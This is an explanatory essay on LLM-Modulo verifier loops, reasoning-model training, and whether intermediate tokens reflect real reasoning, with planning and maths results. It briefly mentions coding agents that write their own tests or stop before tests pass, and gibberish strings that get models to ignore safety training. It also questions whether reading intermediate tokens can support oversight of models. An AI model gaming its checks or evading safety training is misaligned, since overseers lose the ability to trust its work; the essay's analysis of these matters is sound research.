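### What the loop guarantees

If the hard critics are sound, any plan the loop returns is correct according to their model of the problem. But the critics will pass plans that break a rule the model omits, such as a limit on how much weight the hand can lift.

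The loop may never find a plan, because the model has to propose a correct one eventually. Given 15 attempts at each Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 solved 68% of them. If it had a 40% chance on every problem, 15 independent attempts would have solved 1 − 0.6¹⁵, or more than 99.9%, so there were many problems on which it almost never guessed right. The loop also can't show that a goal is impossible. VAL would have rejected all the plans that o1-preview wrote for impossible goals, but the loop can also run out of rounds on a problem that is merely hard.

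Experts work with the model once per domain to write down the rules that the critics use, and the user helps complete the specification once per problem. Kambhampati keeps people out of the cycle of guesses and critiques because participating would take too much of their time, and because of the Clever Hans problem.

### Results

With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics problems, compared with 34% and 14% in earlier single-attempt tests. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, for which it seldom proposed a plausible plan.

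Travel planning is a better test of the idea, since the requests come in ordinary language and mix firm limits with common sense. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400. The position paper cites a success rate of 0.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best prompting methods and says that the loop improved this sixfold. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed figures for 180 requests. Within ten rounds, the success rate rose from 0% to 5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 4.4% to 20.6% for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's gain is large, but about four in five requests still had no acceptable plan.

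Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues extended the tests to three more scheduling tasks in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). Ten rounds with a verifier raised GPT-4o's success rate from 56% to 83% at finding meeting times in people's calendars, and from 3% to 40% at planning trips through several cities. GPT-4o-mini only improved from 6% to 12% on the same trips. On the 200 hardest trips, with ten cities each, GPT-4o solved none alone and six with the verifier.

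In these studies the critics were the benchmarks' own scoring rules, so the model got up to ten attempts with feedback from the same rules used to grade it. The framework is designed to work this way, but someone had already defined a correct answer. Even then, the critics may not cover everything the user wants. In one task, the aim was to meet as many friends as possible, but the critics checked only the formatting and whether each meeting was feasible. A schedule could pass and still leave out a friend whom the traveller had time to see.

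Reasoning models also gained from the loop. Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview in it for up to ten rounds:

| Task (number of problems) | Alone | In the loop | Total cost alone | Total cost in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps (110) | 24% | 98% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban (55) | 13% | 44% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points (50) | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning (180) | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
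| Ten-city trips (200) | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

The researchers thought that o1 used feedback better than earlier models had, but they did not report how it would have done with the same number of fresh attempts and no feedback, so the table cannot establish that. Whatever the cause, o1-preview was nearly perfect on the long Blocksworld problems after only seven rounds. With a verifier, a cheap model can also compete with an expensive one. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70.

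### Who writes the verifier?

Bohnet and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a perfect checker for most planning tasks of interest. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, add that outside verifiers are costly to build and run, and argue that better prompts can replace them. Their prompts include examples of a search, including dead ends, and restate the current state at intervals. They report that models given these prompts beat the human score on Blocksworld. Writing out the state was also part of the procedure that improved Gemini's self-critique, so earlier models probably struggled in large part because they lost track of the state. But neither method guarantees a valid plan.

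Kambhampati replies that models can help build the verifier. GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics for the travel task that matched the existing ones after people made small repairs, mostly to syntax and function calls. This reduces the work of building a verifier, but someone still has to confirm that the code captures the right rules. He also allows critics that cover only part of a problem. In NASA mission planning, for example, specialists each certify that they have no objection from their own point of view. That is a sensible way to run a mission, but it gives less assurance than the formal guarantee available in Blocksworld. For tasks such as writing a good essay, where nobody can define correctness, the framework can use only soft critics.

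The loop is also unnecessary wherever a planning program can solve the problem with less computation, as Kambhampati agrees. He recommends the loop for problems that planning languages cannot easily express, and points out that critics are easier to combine than planners. By this standard, the travel results matter more than the Blocksworld results, which demonstrate the method on a problem that doesn't need it.

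### Writing the search program once

Asking a model to solve every problem separately may be wasteful, even when no ready-made planner is available. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had the model write two pieces of code for a whole domain, one that lists the states that can follow from a given state and one that recognises the goal. In the 24 game, for example, 6 and 4 can be combined to give 24, 10, 2 and so on, and the goal is a list containing only 24. An ordinary search program then uses this code to solve every problem in the domain. Katz and colleagues solved all the problems in four domains after a few calls to the model, while the methods they compared against needed hundreds of thousands of calls and did worse.

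That comparison overstates the advantage over LLM-Modulo, which needs at most 10 or 15 proposals per problem in most of these tests. But 15 rounds on each of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems could still take 9,000 calls. The objection therefore holds where a domain has many similar problems and someone can express its rules in code. It is weaker for a one-off request, or for problems so large that a simple search would run out of time.

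The model's code also needs checking, which a person did in the original version of the method. *Automating Thought of Search*, by Cao, Katz and colleagues, replaced that person with unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. If the goal test wrongly accepts the list 24 and 1, for instance, the system reports the mistake and asks for a revision. This feedback corrects the program that finds plans, rather than individual plans. Most of the models they tested produced fully accurate code in at least one of five trials in each of five domains. The researchers still checked every solution, because passing the tests does not prove that the code is right.

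### Generate-and-test systems and coding agents

Several well-known systems combine a model's guesses with outside checks. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes small programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model uses the best ones to write more. AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in 2025, extends this approach to larger programs. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic program to prove geometry theorems. The model suggests additions to the diagram, such as a new point, and the symbolic program works out what follows from them.

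FunSearch and AlphaGeometry have the same form as LLM-Modulo but did not follow from it. Both came out before the position paper, which cites them as being in the same spirit. AlphaGeometry fits less well, because its symbolic program does much of the reasoning as well as checking the model's answers. Kambhampati's group has described it both ways. The position paper presents it as a loop of proposals and critiques, while Gundawar and colleagues list it among systems that use solvers *instead of* verifiers. AlphaEvolve is closer to the proposal, but testing and revising a program is ordinary engineering practice that LLM-Modulo isn't needed to explain.

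The same goes for current coding agents, which edit a program, run its tests, read the error messages and edit again. Kambhampati noted in 2024 that automated programming had kept to this approach because it had no ready-made solver. He counts unit tests as hard critics, but tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and an agent may write the tests itself or stop before they all pass. A coding agent therefore has the loop but often lacks the independent, sound verifier that gives LLM-Modulo its guarantee.

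Kambhampati also warned in the position paper that enthusiasm for agents confuses acting with planning, and that acting without being able to plan is "a recipe for unpleasant consequences". Coding agents have avoided much of this problem because they can try an edit, see it fail and undo it, and so discover by acting what a planner would have to foresee. They cannot undo a payment or the deletion of a database that has no backup. In LLM-Modulo, critics examine the whole plan before anyone executes it, and a test run afterwards cannot replace that check when an action is irreversible.

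## Do reasoning models reason, and do their intermediate tokens mean anything?

Kambhampati had to explain how o1 and R1 solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems without outside help. He argues that the outside checking now took place during training. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, he and his colleagues argue that reasoning models have the same design as earlier language models and owe their gains largely to verifiers that marked their practice answers.

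### Training with a verifier

The web mostly holds finished work. A published proof rarely includes the drafts and dead ends behind it, and developers hoped that models would learn more if they saw those steps too. Paying people to write out every step costs too much, and conventional solvers can supply the steps only in their own domains, so developers now mostly have the models write the steps.

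DeepSeek trained R1 on questions whose answers a program could mark. For each question, training works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts, each with intermediate tokens followed by an answer.
2. The program marks the answers and ignores the intermediate tokens.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model so that the attempts that passed become more likely.

Kambhampati and colleagues call this compiling the verifier's signal into the generator. Suppose a model stacks A on B too soon in most of its attempts at the three-block problem. VAL rejects those attempts, training makes them rarer, and eventually the model clears A first even without VAL.

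The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds by itself. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.16%, and the model learns nothing from almost every batch of attempts. Training therefore has to start with problems that the model can already solve occasionally and move on to harder ones from there.

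### The inference horizon

Kambhampati uses the term "inference horizon" for the limit of what a model has learned to do this way. R1's multiplication is a simple example. In tests reported in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits, although the method of multiplying them is the same.

An experiment in *Beyond Semantics* links the horizon to the training data. The researchers trained a small model on mazes whose solution records from the search algorithm A\* were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. A program that runs A\* would not start failing just above 3,500 tokens, but the model did. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in the training range, 35.0% of those that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500.

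Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported a similar collapse in much larger models. As the puzzles grew, accuracy eventually fell to zero. The models at first wrote more tokens for harder puzzles, but then wrote fewer, even when they had tokens left to use. Kambhampati said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) that Apple had exposed the inference horizon. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it.

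Bubeck cited no retest, but there is other evidence that the limits have moved a long way, such as GPT-5's valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps. Kambhampati can reply that newer models only have a more distant horizon. That isn't enough to support his argument, because every finite system fails at some point, including people doing long multiplication. He also needs to show that the horizon depends more on the training data than on the difficulty of the problem. The maze experiment is evidence that it does for a small model with known training data. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the leading models, because the companies keep their training data secret.

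### From "cannot plan" to "better generators"

In 2024 Kambhampati wrote that language models cannot plan by themselves. A year later he and his colleagues described reasoning models as "better generators", meaning that more of their guesses are correct. They still recommended using the models inside LLM-Modulo, which had further improved o1-preview's results.

Crediting the verifier can look like a retreat. The 2024 claim made no exception for training, so a model that solves 97% of ordinary Blocksworld problems unaided is a counterexample. The verifier's role helps explain how the model learned to solve them, but the claim was about what models can do.

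Kambhampati's group extends the same view to reasoning models. It calls their training "train time LLM-Modulo" because a verifier again sorts a model's guesses. In its view, the success of these models confirms that progress comes from verifiers.

Both readings are partly right. Kambhampati conceded that models can do more unaided than he had argued, but he did not change his advice about checking their answers. Whether the models now reason is a separate question. The 2025 paper describes their training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval", but leaves open whether they have moved beyond retrieval. How a model was trained cannot settle this, since a chess player who learned from a coach's corrections may still work out her own moves.

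### Why he objects to "thoughts"

A more popular explanation is that reasoning models do better because they think before they answer. DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in R1's intermediate tokens and took their growing length during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason. In their 2026 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues object to both claims. The training rewards only the final answer, so the tokens before it don't have to make sense. They also argue that DeepSeek's algorithm spreads the reward evenly over all the tokens, which itself encourages longer output.

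Kambhampati and his coauthors point to an earlier version of R1 that mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate tokens. DeepSeek retrained the model on readable English examples, and the model's accuracy fell. If the tokens had helped because they expressed clear thoughts, making them clearer should not have lowered accuracy.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It accepts that the tokens improve the answers and that some passages may mean what they appear to mean. It denies that the tokens need such a meaning to improve the answers, or that a reader can rely on it. It also exempts the commands that an agent sends to other programs, which those programs have to interpret.

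As an alternative, they suggest that intermediate tokens are learned prompt augmentations, or additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely:

P(Sol(LLM(*T* + PA), *T*)) > P(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*))

A model is more likely to solve a task when suitable text is added to the prompt, and training teaches the model to write such text for each task. The added text need not make sense to people. Strings of gibberish, for example, can get a model to ignore its safety training. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared the process to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

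The group calls this idea speculative. The inequality fits both this idea and the view it is meant to replace, because sound reasoning also makes a correct answer more likely. For example, if the added text works through the first five actions of the three-block plan, the model will probably get the sixth right. Testing whether the meaning of the text matters requires changing the meaning and seeing what happens to the answers.

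### The maze experiments

Valmeekam and colleagues did this in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A\* scores each cell *n* by *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach it and *h* is an estimate of the steps left to the goal. It keeps a list of cells to explore, and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest score and adds its neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal.

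The researchers trained models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with A\*'s record of its search (the trace) and the correct path. A program then replayed every trace the models wrote for new mazes. It rejected a trace if any step was illegal, such as exploring a wall, or if the trace led to a different path from the one in the answer. The researchers trained other models on the same mazes and paths but swapped the traces, so that each maze came with the trace from a different maze.

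| Type of maze | Traces in training | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct, then reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 43.4% |

The swapped traces are the best evidence for Kambhampati's view. They were unrelated to the maze being solved, yet they helped at least as much as correct ones. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They concluded that a consistent format matters more than correct content. The position paper describes a similar result for ordinary language models, which answered questions better after training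 on wrong steps with right answers than after training on right steps.

It is less clear why irrelevant traces help. They still contain general information about grids, such as which cells are neighbours, and writing them gives the model more passes to work on the maze. Either could improve the answers even if the trace doesn't describe how the model found them.

Validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4% after reinforcement learning, but this is weaker evidence because the test is so strict. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would produce a flawless 500-step trace only 61% of the time, so a trace that fails may be almost entirely correct. On mazes without loops, reinforcement learning raised accuracy and left validity at about 98%.

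That high validity counts against the idea that the models only retrieve. When a model trained on correct traces solved new mazes of the familiar type, its traces nearly always followed legal A\* steps. The length of its traces also rose with the difficulty of these mazes, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This correlation disappeared on unfamiliar mazes, where Palod and colleagues argue that length depends on how far a problem is from the training data. The experiments show that traces can help without being meaningful, but within the range of its training, the model's traces usually described a real search.

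### What readers make of the traces

Kambhampati worries that plausible traces persuade people to accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) with 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each person saw eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

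| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's intermediate tokens | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of those tokens | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the traces accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so the traces helped them somewhat. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces are persuasive but not informative, or the position paper's further claim that they make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. With roughly 100 such judgements in each group, that could be chance.

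Even a confusing trace gave readers some information. When participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and their judgements were right two-thirds of the time. Still, every group accepted about half of the wrong answers, which is a good reason to check the answer itself rather than rely on the trace.

### Tokens as working memory

Tokens can also be essential to a computation without explaining it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person has to write down whatever they will need next, but they can leave out most of the work or use a private code. A language model is in a similar position, because only the text carries information from one pass to the next.

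Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each comes from the earlier ones by the formula

*C*ₙ = *C*₀*C*ₙ₋₁ + *C*₁*C*ₙ₋₂ + … + *C*ₙ₋₁*C*₀

A program needs the first five numbers to work out 42, but they don't show the formula. The program could also write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and subtract ten from each number when it reads it back. The calculation would work just as well, but a reader would misunderstand every number.

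This agrees with Kambhampati that readers can misinterpret the tokens, but does not treat them as only prompts for memory. He told Quanta Magazine that describing each step is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. That may be true of easy problems, but when each step depends on the last, Merrill and Sabharwal's results suggest that a model often cannot get the answer without writing intermediate results. Writing rows of dots instead does not remove that limit. The swapped traces, which carried no information about the maze in training, show only that small mazes do not require written intermediate results.

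All the researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that frontier models may also differ from the small models in these experiments. Some safety researchers hope to oversee advanced models by reading their intermediate tokens, but Kambhampati's group thinks relying on this is unwise and recommends that a third party verify the models' solutions and decisions.

### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than the grids, by a factor that grows as a power of *n*. According to OpenAI, the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, and outside mathematicians checked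 it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

Quanta asked Bubeck whether the model had used outside help such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. Readers cannot confirm the comparison from the published record of the model's reasoning, because that record is a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model.

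In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Lean checked the proof a day later.

When asked about the unit distance result, Kambhampati told Quanta, "We are in wondrous times." He accepts that the models work but disputes the explanation. He noted that many successful systems pair a model with software that checks its output. He still hypothesizes that models working alone do approximate retrieval, which he now places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks a model that has seen enough examples of proof steps can imitate them and combine them into a plausible result for someone to verify.

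"Retrieval" poorly describes a construction that nobody had found in about 80 years. The model may well have learned every technique it used from its training data, but mathematicians also learn their techniques from existing work, and choosing techniques that work together is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. Bubeck thinks the models are moving from recombining knowledge to producing new mathematics, though The Decoder notes that scientific progress may be little more than clever recombination.

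The two proofs refute the broad claim that language models cannot produce sound, original arguments without an outside check as they work. They are less direct evidence about planning, because proofs lack the kind of subgoal interaction that makes Blocksworld difficult. A lemma stays true once someone proves it, whereas stacking A on B stops the hand from picking up B. The recent planning scores are better evidence of whether models can handle such interaction.

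Checking is still necessary despite these proofs, because a successful proof does not show how many failed attempts came before it. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians graded AI answers to ten research problems, and it took experts to tell which answers passed. Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven of the problems.

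OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October made the same problem much larger. The models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and that three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. The same post warns that AI-written Lean code needs its own tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

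A checker can also be part of the search, as in LLM-Modulo. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, had language models write proofs in Lean because they considered the models too unreliable to use alone. Their best agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent that just alternated between writing and checking solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Because Lean checked the proofs, no mathematician had to pick out the nine successes from failed attempts at the other 344.
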